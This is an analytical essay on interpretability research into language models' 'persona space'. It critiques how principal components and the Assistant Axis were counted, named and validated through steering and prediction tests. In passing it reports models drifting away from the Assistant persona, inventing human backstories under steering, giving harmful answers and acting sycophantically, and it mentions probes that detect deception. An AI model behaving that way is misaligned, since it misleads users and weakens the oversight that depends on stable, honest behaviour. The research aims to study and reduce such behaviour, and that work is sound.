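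The most serious problem is correlated noise. A leftover difference in topic or sentence length moves many coordinates together. Shuffling the columns breaks up these correlations along with any persona structure, so the test would count topic and sentence length as real components, even though they are not necessarily dimensions of persona.

Roles also form clusters of similar roles, such as analyst, researcher and examiner, and many roles appear in the PCA twice. If a list consisted of five tight clusters, four components would explain nearly all the variance, even if the clusters had nothing in common. Such a list could produce Gemma's four components. A suitable null model would keep the number and sizes of the clusters but place their centres at random.

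Language models' activations often include a few coordinates with much larger values than the rest. Lu and colleagues centred the role vectors but did not report rescaling the coordinates, so large ones could have a disproportionate effect on the components. If one coordinate had 50 times the standard deviation of each of 4,000 others, it alone would account for 38% of the variance. Parallel analysis guards against this, because shuffling a column leaves its variance unchanged, so the shuffled data have the same large component. Researchers could also rescale every coordinate to equal variance and check whether PC1 still appears.

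Parallel analysis can miss small components when a large one is present. Shuffling turns the large component's variance into apparent noise, which raises the threshold the other components must exceed. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) calls this "shadowing" and finds it even in improved versions of the method. In the older simulations that *Deterministic parallel analysis* reviews, most errors were overcounts. A persona map with a dominant PC1 and correlated noise could produce both kinds of error at once.

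Shuffling the role labels, as Qin and colleagues did with their social levels, can't test PC1's share of the variance, because shuffling leaves the role vectors unchanged.

A better null model would vary something other than the role. For example, the default Assistant could write about 275 subjects, such as tax, volcanoes and chess, with the same number of responses per subject and the same averaging. If the subjects also required about 4, 8 and 19 components, low dimensionality would be a general property of averaged activations in these models. If they required 40, that would be good reason to call persona space unusually compact.

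### One cause that looks like several

PCA can also find too many dimensions when the data vary smoothly along a curve. Suppose five roles run from plain to poetic, and the model has six features that each respond to a small part of this range. The plainest role activates features 1 and 2, the next activates 2 and 3, and so on up to 5 and 6. Only one property distinguishes the roles, but PCA gives the following result:

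| Role | Position on PC1 | Position on PC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plainest | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Fairly plain | 0.87 | −0.20 |
| Middling | 0.00 | −1.02 |
| Fairly poetic | −0.87 | −0.20 |
| Most poetic | −0.87 | 0.71 |

PC1 explains 47% of the variance and PC2 explains 33%, and the participation ratio is 2.8. PC2 is a by-product of fitting straight axes to a curved path. It puts both extremes at one end and the middle at the other, so someone might wrongly name it "intensity".

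Population geneticists once interpreted gradients and waves in principal-component maps of human genetic variation as traces of ancient migrations. Later simulations produced similar patterns simply by making people genetically more similar to their neighbours. PCA could likewise produce gradients and waves from roles that differ gradually from one another, so a smooth pattern in PC2 or PC3 need not have a separate cause.

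This artifact would often appear as an arch in a plot of PC2 against PC1. Measures of local dimension can also help detect it, because a curved path still looks one-dimensional up close. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) applied both global and local measures to 171 emotion vectors. The participation ratio, a global measure, differed between model sizes, while a local estimate based on each vector's nearest neighbours stayed at about 4.3. If the two measures also differed for role vectors, some of the later components might reflect curvature.

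### How much of an ordinary conversation the components explain

Lu and colleagues report that persona components explain 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in ordinary chats. The meaning of this result depends heavily on how many components they counted. They do not say alongside the figure whether they used only the few that together explain 70% of the variance among roles or all several hundred.

A random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space explains $k/d$ of the variance on average. Gemma's activations have more than 4,000 coordinates, so four random directions would explain about 0.1% of the variance and 448 about 10%. If the figure refers to four components, even 19.4% is about 200 times the random share, but if it refers to all 448, 19.4% is only about twice the random share.

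Even the larger ratio would not show that chats vary mainly in persona. Role vectors are averages of activations, so they tend to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot, whatever the cause. For example, with eigenvalues of 6, 2, 1 and 1, a uniformly random direction explains 25% of the variance on average. A direction drawn in proportion to how the activations vary explains about 42%, the inverse of the participation ratio, if longer draws count for more. A fair baseline would therefore use a subspace with the same number of dimensions, built from non-persona averages such as those for the 275 subjects. The principal components of the chats would give the maximum variance that any subspace of that size could explain.

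*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) shows why the baseline matters. The researchers built contrast vectors for eight reasoning personas, including a planner and a verifier. They tracked how strongly four models' activations aligned with each vector during multiple-choice questions, and used this to predict whether the answers were correct. Random directions predicted correctness about as well, though the persona labels made the predictions easier to interpret. The eight vectors had an effective rank of only 1.85 to 3.74, and the researchers suggest that a similar number of random directions covers comparable variance.

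### What a philosophical argument needs from the count

Beckmann and Butlin use low dimensionality in an argument about which parts of an AI system, if any, count as minds. One candidate is the model as it runs in a single conversation, and they propose two others based on personas. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so a drastic change of persona creates a new mind. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms that a model uses whenever it adopts a given persona, so the same mind can appear in many conversations.

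Beckmann and Butlin's argument draws on interpretationism, the view that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well. A theory that attributes beliefs and desires has to be manageable as well as accurate. They argue that a theory based on personas would be manageable "insofar as persona space is low-dimensional and contains relatively few basins of attraction", meaning regions that a model tends to enter and remain in. They call the evidence for low dimensionality promising but limited, because it comes from one study of 275 roles in smaller open-weight models.

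The argument does not need an exact count, because a theory with 19 or even 40 dimensions could still be manageable. But the dimensions must predict behaviour, and the components are ordered by variance. If low-variance components determine whether a character is honest or cruel, a theory based on the first four components could be simple and still predict badly. A better test would count the components needed to predict a character's choices in new situations.

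The model-persona view depends more on whether persona space has separate regions, because without boundaries it would be hard to say when the same persona had returned. The number of dimensions can't settle this, since characters could form a smooth continuum along a single dimension or two distinct clusters in a space of a hundred. Beckmann and Butlin's evidence for regions is that some models drift into a persona during a conversation and are hard to move out of it, and that others acquire similar "evil" personas after training on different kinds of bad advice. An error in the number of dimensions wouldn't affect that evidence or the instance-persona view, which requires only some way to tell when a persona has changed enough to count as a new mind.

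## How the leading component got its name

Eigenvalues measure how widely the roles spread along each component, but a person has to decide what the roles at each end have in common and name the component accordingly. "Similarity to the Assistant" is such a name, and PCA alone is not enough to justify it.

### Reading the two ends

Lu and colleagues named the components by hand, after inspecting which roles had the highest and lowest loadings on each. In two of their models, these were the five most extreme roles at each end of PC1:

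| Model | Far end | Assistant end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor | evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant |
| Llama 3.3 70B | ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard | interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant |

Most roles at the Assistant end assess or explain something. The far end is harder to describe. Lu and colleagues call it "fantastical", which suits Llama's ghost, wraith and leviathan, but a bohemian, a wanderer, an exile and an actor are ordinary people. Elsewhere they describe this end as nonhuman entities together with "human archetypes unlike the Assistant". That description covers both models, but it would be hard to refute because almost any character could count as unlike the Assistant.

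The 275 roles include one called "assistant", which isn't among the five highest on PC1 in any of the three models. This doesn't prove that the component is misnamed, because the role's prompts may describe a human office assistant, and many roles near the high end of PC1 probably have similar loadings. The role's exact loading would still be worth publishing.

After proposing the name, Lu and colleagues checked where the default Assistant falls. For each of the top ten components, they calculated its position within the range of the roles:

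$$p = \frac{x_{\text{default}} - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

The default's distance to the nearer edge is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, which is at most 0.5 inside the range. This distance was 0.03 on PC1 and between 0.27 and 0.50 on the other nine components. If the default's position on a component were uniformly random, it would fall within 0.03 of an edge 6% of the time. With ten independent components, this would happen on at least one of them 46% of the time, but Lu and colleagues had already singled out PC1 based on its roles, so 6% is the fairer figure. The default's position on PC1 is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence.

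However, the check can't show which name is right, because the default Assistant is also professional, analytical, factual and calm.

Position along a direction also differs from closeness to a point. No role can be closer to the Assistant than the Assistant itself, but a role can lie further along the direction. If the default Assistant lies just inside the range, as the description of the check implies, at least one role is further towards the "Assistant" end than the Assistant is. A role can easily exceed the Assistant in a trait, as when an evaluator is more analytical than the default Assistant.

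### Measuring similarity directly

Lu and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the default Assistant's activation and each role vector. This measures resemblance more directly than PC1 does, because it uses the whole activation instead of one component. If PC1 mainly tracks resemblance to the Assistant, the two methods should pick out similar roles.

The roles most and least similar to the default mostly differ from the roles at the two ends of PC1. In Llama, the most similar roles are generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher and reviewer. The least similar are procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist and zealot, all flawed humans, while the far end of PC1 has ghosts and wraiths. In Qwen, the most similar roles are interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator and moderator, and none of these is among the top five on PC1. Across both ends and all three models,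 each method gives 30 roles, and only two match (interpreter and reviewer, both in Llama).

The two rankings could still agree well overall, since lists of five cover only a small part of several hundred role vectors. Lu and colleagues don't report a correlation between the rankings, though they have the numbers to calculate it. But the mismatch suggests that the roles least like the Assistant differ from it largely in ways that PC1 doesn't capture. In Llama, for example, the fool and the procrastinator are among the extreme roles on PC2, at the individual end of the collective–individual contrast.

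### Other names for the same extremes

At least four other contrasts roughly fit the ends of PC1: professional against fantastical, analytic against poetic language, fact against fiction, and calm against dramatic. The 275 roles can't easily separate these from closeness to the Assistant, because consultants tend to have all the properties at one end and bards most of those at the other. Researchers would need characters that combine the properties in unusual ways:

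| Rival name for PC1 | Test case | Position if the rival is right | Position if PC1 measures closeness to the Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional–fantastical | A genie who patiently answers questions | Far end | Near the Assistant |
| Analytic–poetic | The default Assistant, asked to answer in verse | Far end | Near the Assistant |
| Fact–fiction | A helpful computer on an invented starship | Far end | Near the Assistant |
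| Calm–dramatic | A serene monk who declines to give advice | Near the Assistant | Far end |

Similar cases would help distinguish the rival interpretations from one another. An auctioneer is professional but dramatic, a ghost who writes audit reports is fantastical but analytic, and a nature poet can describe real birds in poetic language.

The existing roles are some evidence against "calm". A hermit is at the far end of the component in Llama, and Lu and colleagues list a whale among the nonhuman entities there. Neither is obviously excitable, although a model might still write a hermit's answers in a dramatic style.

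Research on emotions gives another reason for doubt. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) ran PCA on steering vectors for emotions and compared the components with the model's own ratings of each emotion. Valence (how pleasant an emotion is) had a correlation of 0.89 with PC1 at one layer. Arousal, which runs from calm to agitated, was spread over later components, and it took several of them to reach a correlation of 0.87. Calmness was therefore not the leading contrast among emotions. This is only weak evidence about the persona map, because a list of emotions and a list of roles can have different leading components.

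Researchers could test "fact against fiction" by measuring the cosine similarity between PC1 and a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They would have to find both directions in the same context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual a few turns later, or vice versa. A factuality direction found with neutral prompts might therefore mean something different while the model is playing a ghost.

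It would take less work to have people rate the existing roles for professionalism, style, factuality, calmness and resemblance to the Assistant, without showing them the map. A regression could then estimate how well each rating predicts the loadings on PC1. But the ratings would be strongly correlated, which would make these estimates less precise. If two predictors correlate at 0.9, the variance of each estimated effect is $1/(1-0.9^2)$, or about 5.3, times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and the margins of error are about 2.3 times as wide. Adding genies and auctioneers to the list of roles would reduce the correlation.

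### What the trait map adds

The map of 240 traits partly supports the Assistant label. In Gemma, the five traits at the Assistant end of PC1 (methodical, calm, conscientious, moderate and structuralist) are also the five most similar to the default activation. Across both ends and all three models, 12 of the 30 extreme traits match, compared with two of the 30 roles. However, Qwen has no matching traits at the Assistant end.

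However, Lu and colleagues labelled the first trait component "regulated" to "reactive" in Gemma and Qwen, and "agreeable" to "antagonistic" in Llama, rather than naming it after the Assistant. The Gemma and Qwen label is close to the rival calm–dramatic reading. The Llama label could reflect a general contrast between desirable and undesirable traits, with "supportive" at one end and "petty" and "bitter" at the other. Desirability fits Gemma and Qwen less well, because "goofy" and "whimsical" are at Gemma's reactive end and "solemn" is at Qwen's regulated end.

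Developers train assistants to show traits that people value, so almost any component that separates good traits from bad ones will seem to have an Assistant end. Finding traits that Lu and colleagues say "we expect the Assistant to exhibit" at one end is therefore weak support for the component's name. They also don't report where the default falls along the first trait component, though the default's position was the main check on the role map.

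The role map and the trait map both depend on Claude Sonnet 4 and on averaged response tokens, so they could agree even if the leading component is misnamed.

Researchers with other interests have given a similar component a different name. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* interprets the leading component of its 385 trait pairs as intellectual refinement and cognitive competence, and the second as warmth. A helpful assistant would presumably score highly on both.

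### An axis that every model has

The Assistant Axis gets its name from its formula, so it needs no interpretation of this kind. Researchers could produce a "leviathan axis" the same way, by subtracting the average of the other roles from the leviathan's vector. Finding an Assistant Axis in three models therefore doesn't show that it is the main way characters differ.

The evidence for that has to come from its overlap with PC1. Lu and colleagues found a cosine similarity above 0.71 between the two at the middle layer, which means an angle of less than 45 degrees.

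This overlap is partly the default's position on PC1 expressed in another way. With $u_1$ as the unit vector for PC1 and $a$ as the Assistant Axis,

$$\cos(u_1, a) = \frac{u_1 \cdot a}{\|a\|}$$

The numerator of the cosine is the default's distance from the average fully played role along PC1. If that distance is 10, and the distance in all other directions combined is also 10, the cosine is $10/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.71. Because PC1 is the widest component, a default near its edge will tend to produce a high cosine, so the default's position and the high cosine shouldn't count as independent support for the label.

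It would be useful to compare the default's loading on PC1 with the loadings of other characters, which come from almost the same calculation. If the evaluator has a loading of 0.85 and the default has one of 0.71, PC1 is closer to an "evaluator axis" than to an Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues plot the default among the role loadings, so they could make this comparison without collecting new data.

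The overlap sets a minimum for how much the roles vary along the Assistant Axis. The variance along any direction is the sum of the components' variances, each weighted by the squared cosine between that component and the direction. With a cosine of 0.71, the variance along the Assistant Axis is at least half that of PC1, and it is greatest if the rest of the axis lies along PC2. If PC1 explained 40% of the total variance and PC2 explained 10%, the Assistant Axis would explain between 20% and 25%. So in the three main models, the axis captures a substantial part of what PC1 measures, though other directions may capture as much.

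PC1 and the Assistant Axis differed in Llama 3.1 70B. The default Assistant wasn't at one end of PC1, and PC1 didn't clearly distinguish Assistant-like roles. When Lu and colleagues steered the base version of this model, the Assistant Axis gave clearer results than PC1.

The label fits PC1 in three of the four chat models that Lu and colleagues describe. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, has the same developer and number of parameters as Llama 3.3 70B, so model family or size can't explain the difference. The Assistant contrast may be present in Llama 3.1 but have slightly less variance than another contrast, which would make it PC2 or mix it into several components. The default would then be near the edge of a later component or of some combination of components. Alternatively, the earlier release may represent the Assistant less distinctly. The default's position on the first ten components,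 which Lu and colleagues give for their main analysis, would help decide between these explanations.

The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *The Assistant Axis* no longer calls the axis the leading component, and the accompanying lay summary calls it only "one particular direction". The change may have been just to save space, since the shorter abstract also omits the results on pre-trained models and the mystical style of heavily steered ones. But the wider claim had already spread. For example, a figure caption in Beckmann and Butlin says that persona space "is structured mainly by the assistant axis".

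### What prompted characters share with the Assistant

*Many Are My Names* gives a more complicated picture of how personas relate to the Assistant than PC1's label, "similarity to the Assistant", does. The label suggests a single line, with the Assistant at one end and the characters least like it at the other. Danilov and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into smaller parts, to compare three settings in Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model. The model answered as the default Assistant, answered as one of four prompted personas (a janitor at a CD shop, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy), or wrote a story about a character who expressed an emotion.

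For the first two settings, the researchers took 100 everyday messages and rewrote each one to express 25 emotions, directed at the model, the user or someone else. With the stories, this gave 42,500 samples, each with a 50-token response. They looked for features active at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's, or on the words "you" and "I". They discarded features that were rare or equally common everywhere, as well as boundary features that depended on the exact wording of the prompt. This left 108 features at an early layer, 225 at a middle layer and 196 at a later one.

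To find out what each feature did, Danilov and colleagues amplified and suppressed it while the model answered 12 test prompts. A language model described the effects, and the researchers checked them by hand. Some features made other characters behave like the Assistant, for example by offering help, comforting the user or mentioning that they were an AI. Others switched the model between speaking as a character, which the researchers call "Immersive Simulation Mode", and describing that character from outside.

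They then repeated the analysis in Llama 3.1 8B with independently trained autoencoders. The table gives the percentage of responses in which each kind of feature was active. The Assistant figure is an average over several features, which cover only behavioural traits in Gemma but also include AI identity in Llama. The immersion figure is for a single feature in each model.

| Setting | Assistant features, Gemma | Assistant features, Llama | Immersion, Gemma | Immersion, Llama |
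|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant | 82% | 74% | 4% | 0% |
| Prompted personas | 57% | 56% | 45–100% | About 100% |
| Story characters | 2% or less | 0.1% or less | 100% | 100% |

Prompted personas therefore keep much of what the researchers associate with the Assistant and add immersion, while story characters have the immersion without the Assistant features. The wider set of features shows a similar pattern. In Gemma, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the prompted personas at the three layers, but only one, seven and four with the stories.

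At least two dimensions are needed to describe the difference between a janitor who comforts the user and a janitor in a story. On a single line, the two might have the same position because both are immersed, or be far apart because only one has the Assistant's habits. The personas also rank differently depending on the kind of resemblance. The English teacher was most like the Assistant in tone and subject matter, but the factory robot had the strongest Assistant features. Anyone who calls one character "closer to the Assistant" than another would have to specify which kind of resemblance they mean.

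The evidence for a shared core has limits. The Assistant group has only 15 features in Gemma and nine in Llama, and there were only four personas. The speaker was also not the only difference between settings, since the Assistant and the personas replied to a user who expressed emotions, while the story prompts asked for a piece of writing. A feature for comforting the user was active in at least 99.5% of responses from the Assistant and every persona, perhaps only because there was someone to comfort. That explanation works less well for an early AI identity feature, which was active in 47% to 99% of the personas' responses, though it also appeared in stories more often than the other Assistant features did.

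If prompted personas in larger models have a similar core, the map of 275 roles would mostly not show it, because all 275 were prompted personas and centring removes whatever they share. The Assistant Axis is computed by subtracting the role average from the default, which cancels anything present equally in both. It would therefore capture only the part of the core that weakens during role-play, along with immersion and any other differences. PC1 might then mainly separate detached speakers from immersed ones, which would be a fifth interpretation, competing with the four above. Danilov and colleagues suggest a link of this kind, describing immersion as a counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis. They built their own contrast vector between the Assistant and the personas, but they didn't compute PC1 for a large set of roles.

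To test this rival interpretation, researchers could ask one of the original three models to write first-person stories narrated by a consultant and by a ghost, then project the averaged activations onto the published PC1. Both narrators should be near the end of PC1 farthest from the Assistant if the component measures immersion, but the consultant should stay near the Assistant if it measures professionalism. Comparing the ghost as a prompted role with the ghost as a narrator would show whether leaving the chat format moves a character further along PC1 or in a direction that the map doesn't contain.

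## What steering and prediction tests add

A direction can affect a model's behaviour even if its name is doubtful and its rank uncertain. If the Assistant Axis were only a by-product of one list of roles, steering a model along it should have no particular effect on other answers, and a model's position on it should not predict later behaviour. Lu and colleagues tested both expectations, and their results are the best evidence against the claim that the axis is an artifact. However, neither kind of test can show that the axis is the leading direction, because a model may also respond to many directions that explain little variance.

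### Fifty roles close to the Assistant

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one token, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. Lu and colleagues applied this push at every token in a middle layer. They chose 50 roles near the Assistant end of the axis, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Unsteered models usually play these roles while still calling themselves AIs, so the test could show whether steering made them drop that identity.

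Each role had four new system prompts, and each prompt came with five questions about identity, such as "What is your name?" A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then classified who seemed to be speaking in each answer. When the researchers steered away from the Assistant, all three models took on other personas more often, but not the same ones:

| Model | Personas under steering | Under extreme steering |
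|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Human and nonhuman about equally; the most likely to leave the Assistant | Theatrical, mystical prose |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mostly nonhuman, often with software-like or mystical names | Theatrical, mystical prose |
| Qwen 3 32B | Mostly human, with invented birthplaces and careers | Sometimes mystical as well |

For example, Qwen was asked where it came from while playing an economist. Without steering, it named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it, but with steering it gave São Paulo as its birthplace.

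These changes are hard to explain if the axis exists only in the averages. But the test mostly measures whether the model still identifies as an AI, a difference already built into the formula for the axis. A direction that captured only AI identity might therefore pass the test too. Steering towards the Assistant also made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests, which suggests that the axis involves more than self-description.

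### Steering models that have had no post-training

Lu and colleagues also used the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to steer the corresponding base models. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them openings to continue, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions per opening at each steering strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the results into categories.

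Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers with supportive or professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a religious purpose. The speakers also more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Other changes depended on the model. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

This result addresses two weaknesses in the other evidence. The base models wrote their own text here, whereas in the earlier comparison of base and chat Gemma, both versions processed the chat model's text. AI identity also can't easily explain why therapists and consultants became more common. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful, harmless human characters that base models can already play, and that it becomes associated with AI during post-training. "Helpful professional" would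 describe the base-model results at least as well as "Assistant".

### Where PC1 did worse

In chat models, steering with PC1 had much the same effects as steering with the Assistant Axis. The main difference was in Qwen, which produced invented human lives more often and the mystical voice less often when steered with PC1. PC1 did worse than the Assistant Axis in two other tests.

Steering base models with PC1 gave ambiguous results in Llama 3.1 70B, the exception discussed earlier. PC1 worked in base Gemma, but it raised the share of professional occupations more sharply than the Assistant Axis did, and reduced the share of mental-health occupations. It also favoured conscientious traits over agreeable ones slightly more than the Assistant Axis did. For Gemma at least, "professional" may therefore be a better name for PC1, while "helpful" fits the Assistant Axis more closely.

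PC1 was also less useful for activation capping, a form of steering that acts only when a model moves too far from the Assistant. For a direction $v$ of unit length and a minimum position $\tau$, capping changes the activation to

$$h' = h + \max(\tau - h \cdot v,\; 0)\, v$$

Capping raises any activation below a minimum along a chosen direction to that minimum and leaves other activations unchanged. In both Qwen and Llama, capping along PC1 reduced harmful answers less than capping along the Assistant Axis did. Models also lost more general ability with PC1, but Lu and colleagues ran those tests with different software that lowered scores by 2–3%, so that comparison is unreliable.

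### Why a successful push doesn't identify the cause

Suppose a behaviour depends only on how far the activation lies along a unit direction $c$, and a researcher steers with a different unit direction $v$ that has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to $c$. Adding $\alpha v$ moves the activation by $0.71\alpha$ along $c$, so $v$ changes the behaviour as much as $c$ would if the push is about 1.4 times as strong. The part of $v$ perpendicular to $c$ may have side effects or do nothing.

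A second direction, 45 degrees from $c$ on the other side, could steer just as well as $v$ even though it would be at right angles to $v$. So if PC1 and the Assistant Axis both change a model's persona, that doesn't show that either is the direction the model uses. It also doesn't show which label is correct, because the cause might be professionalism, helpfulness or AI identity, and a vector that overlaps with whichever one it is would change the persona.

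Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general version of this argument. For small pushes, the model's output scores are approximately

$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v$$

where $o_0$ is the unsteered output and the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. If some direction $n$ has no effect on the output, so that $Jn = 0$, then $v$ and $v + n$ steer identically. Infinitely many vectors can then produce the same behaviour. Cosine similarity doesn't ignore $n$, however, so two vectors with the same effect can look quite different geometrically.

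They tested this on five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector changed the measured trait by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they count as negligible. They also compared vectors from two methods, a difference of means and PCA. The cosine similarity between the two methods' vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores the vectors produced differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

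The lowest of those similarities is between two sentiment vectors in Llama, which point in largely opposite directions but gave similar scores. They may share a small component that produces the whole effect, but it is also possible that neither changed sentiment much. Equal effects are good evidence that vectors are interchangeable only if both effects are large compared with no steering. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on this example, though it holds only when the steering is weak enough for the linear approximation.

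### Borrowed role vectors and random pushes

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) is a clearer example. It reused the role vectors published by Lu and colleagues to try to reduce sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. The benchmark had 300 philosophical questions, each with a user's stated opinion and two possible answers, presented in both orders.

For comparison, the researchers built a targeted vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They built the borrowed vectors, such as Skeptic minus the default Assistant, without examples of sycophancy, but used such examples to choose the steering strength. They measured the change in the log odds of the answer that agreed with the user, where a change of −0.69 halves the odds.

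| Steering vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted sycophancy vector | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Assistant Axis | −0.38 | −2.41 |
| Ten random vectors (mean ± standard deviation) | −0.15 ± 0.15 | −0.76 ± 0.91 |

On average, the three critical roles had 68% of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. But every role vector was nearly perpendicular to the targeted vector, with a cosine similarity between −0.17 and 0.17. In Gemma, the small overlap was, if anything, in the direction of more sycophancy, so it can't explain why the roles reduced sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues note that low similarity doesn't prove the mechanisms are separate, since perpendicular vectors may still affect the same later computation.

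A push can change behaviour merely by disturbing the model, so steering vectors need to be compared with random ones. The random vectors must be the same size, because a weaker push would disturb the model less. In Gemma, the random vectors did little, and each critical role's effect was at least 2.5 standard deviations beyond their average. In Qwen, the average random push produced 39% of the critical roles' average effect, and random pushes at the targeted vector's setting produced 56% of its effect. The effects of the critical-role and targeted vectors were both within two standard deviations of the random average, so much of their apparent success in Qwen could come from the disturbance.

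The Assistant Axis had the largest effect in Qwen of any vector in the table, but even that effect was less than two standard deviations beyond the average for random vectors. The published axis points towards the default Assistant, while a role vector such as Skeptic points away from it. If Kelkar and colleagues kept the published sign, steering towards the Assistant and steering away from it both reduced sycophancy in Qwen.

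Other role vectors provide a stricter control because they come from the same procedure. In Gemma, three conformist roles (Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator) changed the log odds by only 0.03 on average, so not every role vector reduces sycophancy in that model. Lu and colleagues didn't report results for random vectors in their own steering tests. Their results would be more convincing if compared with steering along random directions, PC2, and contrast vectors for roles such as the leviathan, all at equal strength.

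*Many Are My Names* addresses the related problem that adding any vector that overlaps with a persona axis automatically moves the activation along that axis. Danilov and colleagues steered with single features from their sparse autoencoders and measured the movement along their Assistant–persona axis in later layers. They used randomly chosen features to estimate how much movement the overlap alone would produce, then subtracted it. A group of 11 storytelling features still moved the model significantly towards the prompted personas at most later layers. This is better evidence that the model's own processing connects storytelling with the move away from the Assistant. The researchers present their axis as a measuring scale, not as the only valid direction.

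### Restoring the position without the behaviour

A model's position on the axis can also change without the expected change in behaviour. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied persona drift, a gradual or sudden departure from the usual Assistant, in long coding sessions. For example, a model asked for its favourite programming language in a new chat might answer that it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it might choose Python.

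In one experiment, researchers steered Qwen 3 32B back along the axis that Lu and colleagues had published, at three strengths. The activations moved towards the Assistant's usual position, as they must when the axis is added to them. But the answers' average score for Assistant-like behaviour fell by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 3. Three strengths and an unsteered baseline are too few to give good evidence that steering made the answers worse. The result does show that a normal position on the axis doesn't guarantee normal Assistant behaviour, at least when that behaviour is measured by whether the model disclaims personal preferences.

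### What a position on the axis predicts

To test prediction, Lu and colleagues had language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with each of the three target models, which had no system prompt. The target models mostly stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Their positions on PC1 showed the same broad pattern.

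In a separate test, each conversation began with a role prompt and an unrelated question, followed by a harmful request. The researchers compared the first answer's position on the Assistant Axis with how often the second answer was harmful. Harmful answers were more common when the first answer was further from the Assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across models. Position therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers.

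This test is not fully independent of the map, because it used the same 275 roles that produced the axis. Answers near the Assistant end rarely led to harm, but answers further away could come from harmless or dangerous characters. A position near the Assistant end is therefore a better sign of safety than a distant position is of danger. Researchers would need to compare the Assistant Axis with other directions to show that it has special predictive value, because Herrmann and colleagues found that random directions predicted correct answers about as well as persona vectors.

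### Persona drift or a change of subject

The conversation results might reflect subject matter more than persona. A model may produce different activations when discussing grief than when fixing code, even if the same Assistant is speaking. The user's latest message explains 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position, but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous answer's position.

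The two figures are compatible with a simple account in which the position just follows the latest message. Let the position at turn $t$ be $p_t = s_t + e_t$, where $s_t$ depends on that message and $e_t$ is unrelated noise. Suppose that messages account for 65% of the variance, and that the effects of successive messages have a correlation of $\rho$ because they belong to the same conversation. If the noise is independent at each turn, the latest message predicts this share of the variance in the change:

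$$R^2_{\Delta} = \frac{0.65\,(1-\rho)^2}{2 \times 0.65\,(1-\rho) + 2 \times 0.35}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the result is 0.12, close to the reported 0.10, so the low figure doesn't mean that messages have little to do with changes in position. It also doesn't require a persona that drifts further at every turn, because a conversation that gradually moves from practical requests to personal feelings would produce a similar trend.

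Similarly, Ding and colleagues found that text from an unrelated coding session, or the real session in shuffled order, changed the models' answers about as much as the original session did. The content of a long context can evidently change how a model speaks, even if it doesn't record a particular history.

There is also evidence that the persona changes along with the subject. *Many Are My Names* found that, among emotional contexts, the feature most closely tied to immersed role-play was most common when users expressed stress or anger. It was active in 23% of Gemma's default Assistant responses to stress and 16% of those to anger, and less often when the emotion belonged to a third party. In the responses where it was active, the researchers found that the Assistant sometimes used stage directions or a theatrical voice. Suppressing immersion moved the Assistant back towards its usual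 style. Emotional subjects can therefore change the persona, which makes it hard to treat subject and persona as rival explanations.

The responses behind the original map could help separate them, because every role answered the same 240 questions. For role $r$ and question $q$, researchers could write the position on the axis as

$$p_{rq} = m + a_r + b_q + e_{rq}$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $a_r$ is the effect of the role, $b_q$ is the effect of the question, and $e_{rq}$ is everything else. If the questions explained nearly as much variance as the roles, a low position in a real conversation would say little about persona. The default Assistant's own answers would be especially useful, since they show how far the position moves when only the question changes.

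### Persona directions on other people's data

Mahadik and Skapars provide the most demanding test of whether directions from prompted roles apply outside the data that produced them. They studied probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a behaviour such as deception from a model's activations. A probe often works on the dataset used to train it but fails on another because it has learned incidental features, such as the format of the prompts. They tested whether persona directions would avoid this problem.

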